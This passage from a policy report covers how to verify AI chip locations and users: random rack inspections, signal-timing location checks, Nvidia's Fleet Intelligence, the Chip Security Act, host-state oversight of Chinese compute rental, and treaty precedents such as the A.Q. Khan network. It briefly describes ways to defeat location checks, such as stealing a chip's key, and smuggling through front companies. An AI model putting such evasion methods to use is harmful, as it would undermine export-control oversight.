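In fact, 56 racks are enough here, because the inspectors would not pick the same rack twice. The required sample hardly grows with the size of the data center, so 59 racks would also be enough if Birch had 5,000 racks and had sold 250 of them.

Small diversions are harder to catch. If Birch sold only five of its 500 racks (360 chips), the inspectors would have to check 225 racks for the same chance of finding one missing. A sample also gives only a rough estimate of how much was diverted. If three of 59 racks were missing, the best estimate would be that 5% of all the racks were gone, but anything from about 1% to 14% would be plausible. The inspectors would then have to count everything.

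The same method could settle the question about state B. If 7,000 of its 85,000 chips were gone, inspectors who asked to see 35 chips, picked at random by serial number from the makers' records, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would have to travel to many sites but would no longer depend on the customs estimate. Neither method would find chips that had entered state B without appearing in any maker's records.

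### How a chip can prove where it is

A chip could report its position from GPS, but satellite signals are weak inside data centers, and researchers have built a device that fakes them for about $200. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, so:

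maximum distance in km = 200 × one-way travel time in milliseconds

Suppose a trusted "landmark" server in Johor sends a random number to a chip and receives its signed answer eight milliseconds later. The signal had at most four milliseconds to travel each way, and it covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is at most 800 km away. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Johor, so the chip can't be in China. A radio link could carry the signal at up to 300 km per millisecond, but even then the chip would be at most 1,200 km away.

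A quick answer proves that the chip is near, because the operator cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the operator can delay it and internet traffic often takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km through several European cities, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. If regulators assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, to guard against every trick, IAPS expects that the test might fail more than half the time to confirm the location of chips that are where their operators say they are.

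Landmarks in several places can narrow down the chip's location, because it must lie within range of all of them. A more recent technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that landmarks first measure how long signals take to travel between them, to learn how fast the local networks are. Each landmark then sends about 20 messages to the chip and uses the fastest reply. In research that the outline cites, 80 landmarks in Europe were enough to locate computers to within about 100 km. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that good accuracy worldwide would require fewer than 500. IAPS estimates that building such a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, about the price of 23 of Indosat's Blackwell chips.

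Other estimates of the accuracy range from 20 miles at best to about 50 miles, a figure from the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks. Any of these would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell Johor, in Malaysia, from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait. That rarely matters for US export controls, but it would matter under an agreement in which each country reported the chips on its own soil.

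The most serious attack is to steal a chip's key. A computer in Johor could then answer for a chip in Shanghai, and the response times would be consistent with a chip in Johor. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of a stored key. The method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests. An attacker could also make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is by using a private fiber line that is faster than the public networks on which the distance estimates are based.

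IAPS thinks that timing checks would deter most companies, especially if regulators also kept a registry of chips, but that an intelligence agency might defeat them. A verifier dealing with a determined state should therefore use timing checks to decide where to send inspectors, not to replace them. A chip that stops responding may be in storage or under repair, but its failure to respond gives inspectors a reason to ask to see it.

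### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, began in 2025 as optional software. Reuters reported then that it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. The tool also monitors the health of a customer's chips and checks them cryptographically for tampering.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported and about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds;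 Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

Voltgrid News also reports that the tool's attestation works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Older chips may also be capable of it, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s. But many of the chips already abroad are H100s and H200s, and inspectors will have to count those in person unless Nvidia extends the tool to them.

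The operator installs and runs the software, so the method relies on signatures and timing rather than the operator's honesty. It also depends on Nvidia, which makes the chips and issues the keys. An independent body could reduce this dependence by running its own landmark servers.

Operators have a good reason to cooperate. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would install Nvidia's fleet intelligence tool if this helped its customers get approval to buy chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

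### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. Exporters would have to notify BIS if they learned that a chip was outside its authorized destination.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but it has since required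 Fleet Intelligence, which makes the association's objection hard to maintain.

*Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, argues that location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety replies that timing checks need only a software update, and that the bill could not be read as requiring a "kill switch" that disables chips remotely. But a ban on kill switches doesn't remove the risk of bugs in the software, and a database of chip locations would be valuable to spies. Careful design can limit both risks, since the software only has to sign short messages and the database could record the country but not the exact address.

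The bill also leaves much to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Commerce could choose timing checks, but "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would also satisfy the law. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Commerce could require such inspections in its regulations even if Congress doesn't change the wording.

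As of early December 2026, the bill was close to passing but not yet law. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to release the text within days.

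### The right chip with the wrong user

Counting and locating chips can catch diversion, but it cannot identify who is using a chip over a network. The technical outline on location checks explicitly excludes the use of cloud chips in permitted countries, and the Atlantic Council concedes that location data alone can't show how someone uses a chip. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) offered in June would have Commerce look for ways to verify whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but none of the methods above could detect illegal access.

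Indosat's 32 racks would have passed all of these tests while INF Tech was training its models on them. The import records would have balanced, inspectors would have found every serial number, and each chip would have responded from Indonesia within a few milliseconds.

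## Which host states could see these arrangements, and do they look?

Host states could see much more of these arrangements than they have tried to. Malaysia can inspect data centers and search customs records, but it doesn't require operators to report who uses their chips. Singapore has charged five people and six companies in a server fraud case, but the charges are for lying to server makers or handling the proceeds, not for breaking American export rules. Other hosts mostly know which company runs a data center but little about its customers. Host states had little reason to ask who the customers were, because they all earn money from the business and renting chips to Chinese companies broke no US rule until November 2026.

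### What makes a country a likely host?

A sponsor needs a host country that can get chips. Until November 2026, suppliers could in practice ship Nvidia's best chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil without a US licence. Shipments to the Gulf states had required a licence since October 2023.

The chips also need electricity. Malaysia attracted American and Chinese technology companies with cheap land and power, according to DealStreetAsia's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*. Singapore has little of either. It stopped approving new data centers for three years, until January 2022, and later made only 300 MW available for the near term, less than the DayOne campus in Johor has alone. Developers moved to Malaysia, which by 2025 had more than two thirds of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's five main growth markets.

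Most of the region's data centers are colocation sites, the type whose operators know least about what happens inside. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, puts the share at 84%, while in the United States companies built 48% of live capacity for their own use. She estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant. She could not identify the tenant for almost a third of the capacity, and if all of those tenants were Chinese, the share would be 63%.

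Host states also benefit from not asking who uses the chips. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) notes that Southeast Asia's appeal has rested partly on its willingness to do business with both Washington and Beijing. In April 2025 Malaysia and China promised closer cooperation on AI. Three months later, under pressure from Washington, Malaysia restricted exports of American AI chips. A government in this position sells the same land and electricity whoever uses the chips, and if it had a list of Chinese users, it would have to act on it or explain why it hadn't.

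### Malaysia

Malaysia has the most to lose. It approved RM1.25 billion of data center investment in 2021. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026 it approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) for data centers and cloud computing, or 35.2% of all approved investment. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites industry insiders who estimate that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity now in operation serves the Chinese market. If that half held only AI chips, at the same density as the DayOne campus, it would hold about 860,000 H100-equivalents. The real number must be lower, since Chinese tenants also run shopping and video services there, but Malaysia alone could hold a large part of the 1.03 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates for all Chinese rental abroad.

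Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, so it has no ready count of them. Its customs service does have import declarations, and Bloomberg was able to work out Megaspeed's imports from these. Since July 2025 the government has used the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, its law on sensitive exports, to require a permit for exporting American high-performance chips or moving them through the country. If it had matched imports against permits from then on, it would have known roughly how many chips should still be in the country. But in November 2026, 16 months later, the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether any of the chips had left, so the government evidently had not been keeping a running count.

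The permit does not cover rental, because no chip leaves the country when a Chinese customer uses it remotely. DealStreetAsia points out that the rules also did not stop Chinese data centers from importing American chips and using them in Malaysia. When reporters asked about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that if a company buys chips for its own data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

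Officials know more about owners, because they can search the ownership register and they follow the industry closely. Johor saw no reason to object when DayOne split from GDS. The state's data center coordinator, Lee Ting Han, said openly that such "rebranding" was probably meant to attract a wider range of clients because of the trade tension.

Malaysian regulations do not require data centers to disclose their end users, but the investment authority, MIDA, has some information about tenants. On the day Malaysia responded to the US listing of Megaspeed, its trade ministry said, based on MIDA's records, that PT Megaspeed International was neither an operator nor a tenant in any Malaysian data center, according to Tan Ai Leng's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). A list of tenants would still miss many sponsors. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix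 ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. A tenant list would include Speedmatrix but not necessarily Alibaba.

Nvidia asks for more than Malaysia does. Teoh reports that the company requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. ByteDance's share of Nscale's revenue was well above 49%, so it isn't clear how Nvidia measures Chinese business or how strictly it enforces the limit.

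Malaysia's position on Megaspeed changed within days. On November 10, 2026, Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had asked. On November 13 his ministry said that its visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were part of regular monitoring and had not cleared anyone. By November 18 Malaysia was investigating the company, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari still wanted names and shipping manifests from anyone alleging that chips had left, adding, "We cannot simply accuse." That standard is fair for a prosecution but works badly for regular monitoring, because the Malaysian government is better placed than any accuser to get the manifests.

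After the US listing, MIDA prepared a notice advising every data center not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies. This goes further than the Entity List, which doesn't cover rental. But the notice is only advice, and it names only companies the US had already listed, so it wouldn't cover a new shell company with the same customers.

The government is also considering a law that would require anyone planning a data center to disclose its operator, its location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells) it will bring in. This would largely answer the question about chips, at least for new sites. As Johari described it, the law would not require the names of tenants or users, and it may not cover the 55 data centers already operating.

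### Singapore

Singapore matters mainly as a place where companies register, sign contracts and receive invoices, and few chips physically arrive there. Its officials are therefore better placed to find a false buyer than a hidden cluster.

Singapore's main case began with an anonymous tip that servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, were going to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown destination. Police charged three men with fraud in February 2025. The next month, prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). Police were investigating 22 people and companies in all, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

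The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) gives the clearest account of the charges. Between November 2023 and February 2025, three officers of the Aperia group of companies allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that a company he controlled, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them to other companies, which is how an ordinary cloud provider would describe its business.

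On November 13, 2026, police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. Two companies he helped run had acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). That would be about 7,300 chips if each server held eight. Police say Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

Under this approach, prosecutors can use emails and order forms to prove that a buyer lied to a supplier, without having to trace a server to China. Each fraud charge also carries up to 20 years in prison, a much heavier penalty than for a false entry in a company register. Police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million), which they say Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, bought partly with criminal proceeds.

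But fraud law applies only if someone deceived the supplier. Aivres knew that Indosat was buying its racks for INF Tech, so a similar deal in Singapore would not have involved lying to the seller. An honest cloud company would not commit fraud by renting chips to a Chinese customer either.

The case has also moved slowly. *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026) reports that the first three defendants had not entered pleas by July 2026, and there was apparently no verdict by mid-November, almost 21 months after the first charges. At a hearing in 2025, prosecutors said police needed more time to get answers from overseas parties, according to The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*. The suppliers' records are essential because the case depends on whether what Aperia told Dell differs from what Aperia did.

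Singapore also complained that it had received little American help with its Megaspeed inquiry. Washington stresses the joint check that the two countries carried out in June 2025. Both accounts can be true, since Singapore could have given access to US agents who later shared little of what they learned. The two governments then held talks in Washington on November 12 and 13 and agreed to continue them, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. On November 24 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was working with the United States on enforcement. Officials were checking end users and documents, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

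### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Indonesia's records of the INF Tech deal would have shown 32 racks being imported by Indosat, a well-known telecommunications company in which the state holds a minority stake. A 2020 regulation requires online service providers, including cloud companies, to register and to give officials access to systems and data for supervision and criminal investigations. Indonesia could therefore have asked who was using the racks, but it had no obvious reason to. Unlike Malaysia, Indonesia has also long lacked a general law on exports of sensitive goods, so an official who learned of a plan to ship the racks onward might have had trouble stopping it.

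Thailand's weak point is ownership. Thai law limits foreign ownership in many service industries, and foreigners have often got around the limits by having Thai citizens hold shares for them. Officials run repeated campaigns against these nominees. The Board of Investment can exempt data center projects it approves from these limits, so a large investor like TikTok can own its site openly but has to tell the board about its plans. A smaller company that rents out chips without applying for board approval gets less scrutiny. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of capacity in both Thailand and Malaysia has links to China.

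Brazil has abundant wind and solar power, and in December 2025 TikTok announced a data center in the northeastern state of Ceará, with planned investment of more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion). Brazil's public company database names the partners in most limited companies, which makes direct owners easier to find than in Malaysia. In September 2025 the government introduced temporary tax relief that required data centers to offer at least 10% of their capacity to the domestic market. To enforce this, officials would need to know which customers are Brazilian, but not who the foreign customers are.

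### Hosts outside the five listed countries

The US government does much of the monitoring in the Gulf. In November 2025 it authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Emirati and Saudi governments are close to these companies and hardly need a register to know who owns them. The required reports are not public, so outsiders have to trust that they are complete.

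Japan has had a system of beneficial-ownership lists since 2022, but filing is voluntary. Datasection, Tencent's supplier, is listed in Tokyo and must announce large contracts to investors. Garcia Herrero reports that Japanese deals are already under review because of the US rule.

Australia has better ownership records for some sites. Its critical infrastructure law requires data centers that serve the government or other essential industries to report who controls them, including most holders of a stake of 10% or more. A cluster that served only a foreign AI developer might fall outside the law.

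Norway, where Nscale hosts ByteDance, requires more disclosure from data centers than most host states do. Since 2025 it has required data centers with more than half a megawatt of power to register with the communications regulator. Almost any cluster large enough to require a US licence would exceed that threshold. Operators must say who owns and runs the site and what services it offers. They don't have to list their customers, so the entry for the ByteDance cluster could be complete and accurate without mentioning ByteDance.

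### What has happened to lending and projects?

Lenders reacted before BIS released the rule. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled by November 13, after news of the Megaspeed inquiry had spread and companies expected new controls. The executives expected delays of up to six months. By the same date, YTL Power, which owns the conglomerate's data centers, had lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion (about $1.3 billion), in less than a week.

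One Malaysian investment banker said that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". Banks therefore have a strong reason to find out who a data center's tenants are, even though Malaysian law doesn't require the operator to disclose them. A bank can refuse the loan if the borrower won't answer.

The slowdown has causes other than the rule. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data center and cloud investment in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that from the nine-month total leaves RM27.7 billion for July to September, about 40% below the average of the two previous quarters. Individual approvals are large, so one weak quarter may mean little, but this one ended before the November events.

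After the rule came out, a property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects depending heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. Some of it might not have been built even without the rule. The same source said operators reserve more electricity than they need in order to lock in the price, even if they later pay a penalty for not using it. Malaysia's 117 approved data centers have a combined maximum demand of 23,500 MW, nearly 17 times the capacity now running, so planned projects are a poor measure of what the country stands to lose.

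The risk to banks is also hard to measure. Since 2023, data center borrowers in Southeast Asia have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, each funded by several banks. Garcia Herrero finds that local banks provided 31% of this and Chinese banks 12%. She could identify only $3.6 billion in loans from these two groups to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese customers, but warns that the data are scarce. Chinese banks have lent far more to the customers themselves. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion toward a loan to ByteDance, reportedly to finance data centers in the region.

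American customers are the most likely replacements for the Chinese tenants Malaysia could lose because of American policy, but they may not fill the gap. The new rule favors them, but President Trump announced in November that he wanted to restrict American companies from building data centers overseas. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimates that this could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026).

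### Is demand moving to other countries?

There is little evidence yet that Chinese demand is moving to countries that BIS has not listed. The rule had been in force for only 16 days by December 5, and a new data center usually takes more than a year to build. The clearest shift so far is toward Chinese-made chips. Tencent's deal with Nscale, made public after the rule took effect, is in Indonesia, a listed country, although the companies may have agreed on it before then.

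Moving to another country would not help a Chinese company that rents openly, because the licence for serving it applies everywhere. ByteDance would face the same limit in Norway or Finland as in Malaysia. Moving would help a company that hides behind an intermediary. A supplier shipping chips to a front company in Johor must now apply for a destination licence, which gives BIS a chance to ask about the buyer. Shipments to most unlisted countries need no such application, so by making concealment harder in five countries, the listing makes the others relatively more attractive.

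About two thirds of Chinese companies' overseas demand for rented compute is in Southeast Asia, according to Garcia Herrero. The other third is in other regions, so the companies already have alternatives. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that she cites, expects rented foreign compute to grow from 23% of China's total in 2026 to 32% in 2027, though the new rule could prevent that. She suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases and US licence decisions. Server imports by unlisted countries would also be worth watching, because chips have to arrive before anyone can rent them.

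### The hosts' case and Washington's

Singapore has stated the argument about sovereignty most clearly. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), it doesn't enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it expects companies to take them into account and acts against those that evade them through fraud. This division of labor is reasonable, because few governments would send their police to enforce another country's policy that their own parliament never voted on, especially when the business was also lawful under American rules.

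The hosts can also say that Washington asks for more help than it offers. It shared little evidence with Singapore, gave Malaysia a new rule that the country's trade minister had to ask US officials to explain, and exempted American buyers from the licence that Malaysian companies now need. A Malaysian cloud company can see that exemption more as protection for its American competitors than as a security measure.

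The US government replies that the chips depend on American technology, that buyers accept conditions when they order them, and that the chip ban makes little sense without limits on rental. Officials worry that some of the renters work for China's military. In January 2025, US lawmakers singled out Singapore and proposed strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China. The host states have mostly given way, because their data center industries would be worth little without Nvidia's chips. Malaysia has told its operators to comply with the US rules.

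Host states have good reasons not to police compute rental for another government, but those reasons don't explain why they know so little about their own data centers. Johor's vetting committee had rejected about 30% of applications by late 2024, mostly over water and energy use. Since the committee already screens applicants, it could also ask who will own the servers and who will use them.

The table shows what each government can learn routinely, without opening an investigation.

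| Host state | Which chips came in? | Who owns them? | Who uses them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Partly, from customs declarations; a planned law would count GPUs at new sites | Mostly, if companies file honestly | No duty to report users, but officials have records of some tenants |
| Singapore | Partly, though few chips land there | Mostly, including declared nominees | No general duty to report |
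| Indonesia | Partly, from customs declarations | Partly | Only if officials ask the provider |
| Thailand | Partly, from customs declarations | Partly; undeclared nominees are a known problem | Only what approved investors tell the investment board |
| Brazil | Partly, from customs declarations | Direct owners, mostly | At most the share of domestic customers |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Yes, through US licences | Yes, for the main state-backed companies | Possibly, through confidential reports |
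| Japan | Partly, from customs declarations | Partly; ownership lists are voluntary | Only large contracts that listed companies announce |
| Australia | Partly, from customs declarations | Yes, for sites under the infrastructure law | No general duty to report |
| Norway | Partly, from customs declarations | The site's owner, but not always the chips' | Type of service, but not the customer |

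## How would an international AI agreement deal with clusters hosted abroad?

An AI agreement would probably require the host state to declare a foreign-hosted cluster, since treaties on nuclear material and chemical weapons assign responsibility mainly by territory, as does the most detailed draft of an AI agreement. The host's declaration is enough if the agreement restricts what anyone may do with AI chips, but not if it limits how much compute each state may use, because the host may not know whose computing it is reporting. In that case, the sponsor's state could also file a declaration for the verifier to compare with the host's. The comparison would reveal a cluster that only one of the states declared, but not one that both had agreed to leave out.

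### Who should declare Alder's cluster?

Suppose Alder, an AI developer in state A, rents 16,000 B200s from Birch in state B, and Birch belongs to Cedar, a holding company in state C. If an agreement tells each state to declare "its" compute, all three can claim that the cluster is someone else's, because state A has no chips, state B has no AI developer, and state C has only a shareholder. All three could also declare the cluster, and the verifier would then count 48,000 chips.

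*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, cites a distinction between three levels of control over compute: the territory where the chips are located, the nationality of the cloud provider, and the nationality of the company that supplied the accelerators. In the example, the chips are in state B, the cloud provider is from B or C, and the supplier, Nvidia, is based in the United States, so none of the three levels gives control to state A, where the customer is.

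This omission matters more for some agreements than for others. A ban on training runs above a certain size applies to Alder's run no matter who ordered it, and inspectors in state B could enforce the ban without knowing about Alder. But suppose the agreement lets each state use at most 100,000 H100-equivalents. Alder's rental is about 36,000, and the verifier has to decide which state's quota it counts against. If it always counts against the host's, state A can escape its own limit by renting in countries with unused quota. After a violation, the verifier would also need to know the sponsor to decide which government to hold responsible.

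### What the nuclear and chemical treaties require

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards. These are inspections and records of nuclear material that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Article III applies safeguards to peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Text of the Treaty*).

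If an agreement on AI chips used the word "territory", state B would be responsible for Alder's cluster. The words "control anywhere" could make state A responsible too, but only if its government controlled the computing. International law attributes a private company's conduct to a state only in limited cases, such as when the company acts on the government's instructions. State A would probably be responsible for a government laboratory that rented chips in state B, but probably not for Alder, which is a private company. A government that wanted to hide its computing would therefore have a reason to work through a private company.

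The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each party to declare the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, and any in a place under its jurisdiction or control. If the same rule applied to chips, state B would again have to declare them. State C would have to declare them only if its government owned them, and state A would not have to, because renting is not possession.

The convention also contains a real double declaration. A party must declare chemical weapons it abandoned in another country, and that country must declare them too. Japan and China both declared the weapons that Japanese forces left in China by the end of the Second World War. For the most dangerous chemicals, the exporting and importing states each notify the inspectors at least 30 days before a transfer. For less dangerous ones, they report their yearly trade with each partner, and their figures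 often differ for ordinary reasons, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January. Double declarations of compute would produce similar false alarms.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, gives inspectors more information and access than the older safeguards agreements. An exporting state reports which specialized nuclear equipment it has shipped and where, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm. Under a similar rule for chips, if state B registered only 10,000 of the 16,000 chips that another state had reported shipping there, the verifier would know to ask about the rest. But exporters have 60 days after the end of each quarter to report, and the importer has another 60 days to answer, so a mismatch could take about seven months to appear. States A and C would not appear in these reports, because no chips went there.

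A different clause of the protocol fits rented compute better. It requires each state to describe certain nuclear research "carried out anywhere" if its government funds, specifically authorizes or controls the research, or if others do the research on its behalf. Under an AI version, state A would have to declare Alder's cluster if A's government had paid for it. Negotiators could extend the clause to every company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in state A, a test that US chip rules already use.

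| Formula, applied to AI chips | Must state A (the user) declare? | Must state B (the host) declare? | Must state C (the owner) declare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT: territory, jurisdiction or control | Only if its government controls the computing | Yes | Only if its government controls the computing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: possession or place | Only if its government owns the chips or controls the site | Yes | Only if its government owns the chips or controls the site |
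| Additional Protocol: exports and imports | No | It confirms the import if asked | No |
| Additional Protocol: research on the state's behalf | If its government paid for or ordered the work | For its own government's work, and for some private work | If its government paid for or ordered the work |
| The same clause, extended to companies | Yes | As above | If Cedar paid for or ordered the work |

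### A factory in Malaysia and a trader in Dubai

The closest precedent is the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, but it bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, through companies in other countries.

Khan's associate B.S.A. Tahir, a Dubai-based businessman, arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) in Malaysia to make many of the parts. SCOPE built a factory in Shah Alam to fill the order, according to Malaysian police findings in the Taipei Times (2004). The customer on the $3.4 million contract was Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai trading firm. SCOPE made more than 25,000 parts for it, according to Fox News' *Police: Khan Sold Iran Nuke Equipment for $3M*.

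The network hid the customer and the purpose of the parts, but it did not hide the factory. SCOPE was a genuine engineering company whose largest shareholder was the Malaysian prime minister's son. CBS News reported that SCOPE said it did not know what the parts were for. According to the police report published by Iran Watch, SCOPE also made parts for cars and the oil industry, and the centrifuge components could not form a complete machine on their own. An official who read SCOPE's contract would have found a buyer in Dubai and no mention of Libya.

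Intelligence agencies exposed the AQ Khan network, not inspectors or company registers. The Malaysian company SCOPE sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, according to OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*. On October 4, 2003, officials in the Italian port of Taranto searched the German-owned ship *BBC China* and confiscated five containers bound for Libya. Malaysia found out five weeks later, when the CIA and MI6 met the head of its police intelligence branch, according to the *Malaysia Police Report into AQ Khan network* (2004). By then Libya had been buying from the network for about six years. *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, counts the seizure among the most consequential ever made against the spread of nuclear weapons.

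Much of the paperwork had existed all along. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces a supplier's records of aluminum for the centrifuge parts. The network needed hundreds of tonnes of this aluminum. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, says the case exposed deficiencies in Malaysia's export controls. In 2010, Malaysia passed the Strategic Trade Act, which it now applies to AI chips.

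Matching exports with imports might not have helped, because Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Libya had no Additional Protocol in force in 2003. Even with one, Malaysia could have reported the exports only if it had known the parts were for centrifuges.

The arrangement resembles a rental through a reseller, with SCOPE in Birch's place, the Dubai firm as the reseller and Libya as Alder. But investigators succeeded there because they found containers on a ship, and a sponsor that rents compute never has to import the chips. It receives only the finished model. A model like DeepSeek's V3 takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone, so inspectors could search every building in state A and find nothing.

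Investigators also have less time to act against a cluster than against an enrichment program. At the time of the seizure, about ten months after SCOPE's first shipment, Libya still had no working enrichment plant. In the same time, the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia could perform about 7 × 10^26 operations, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. But a cluster that size draws too much power to pass for a car parts factory, and the host can switch it off, whereas Libya kept the centrifuges it had received until it gave up its program.

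### What the AI proposals cover

Proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on finding chips and checking what they do. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centers and training runs. They set no size threshold of their own and give no rule for compute hosted abroad. One warning sign they list is a surge in chip imports beyond what a region's declared data centers need, but Alder's rental would cause no such surge if state B had declared the building. They also suggest that banks flag large hardware purchases, but note that shell corporations could be used to get around this. Some of their methods, including satellite imaging, don't need the monitored state's permission, so they would also work on states outside the agreement.

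In Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), states would report the data centers that house their AI chips, and inspectors would check a random sample of the chips. A central registry would list each chip's owner and location, and owners would update it after every sale. Alder's contract with Birch is not a sale, so it would not change the registry. Scher and Thiergart set no size threshold for data centers, but warn that 20 sites with 5,000 chips each might be able to share one large training run. They favor concentrating chips in fewer countries, for instance through export controls, so that fewer governments' participation is crucial. They argue that for this purpose the location of the chips matters more than who owns or uses them, which is right for a limit on training runs but not for national quotas.

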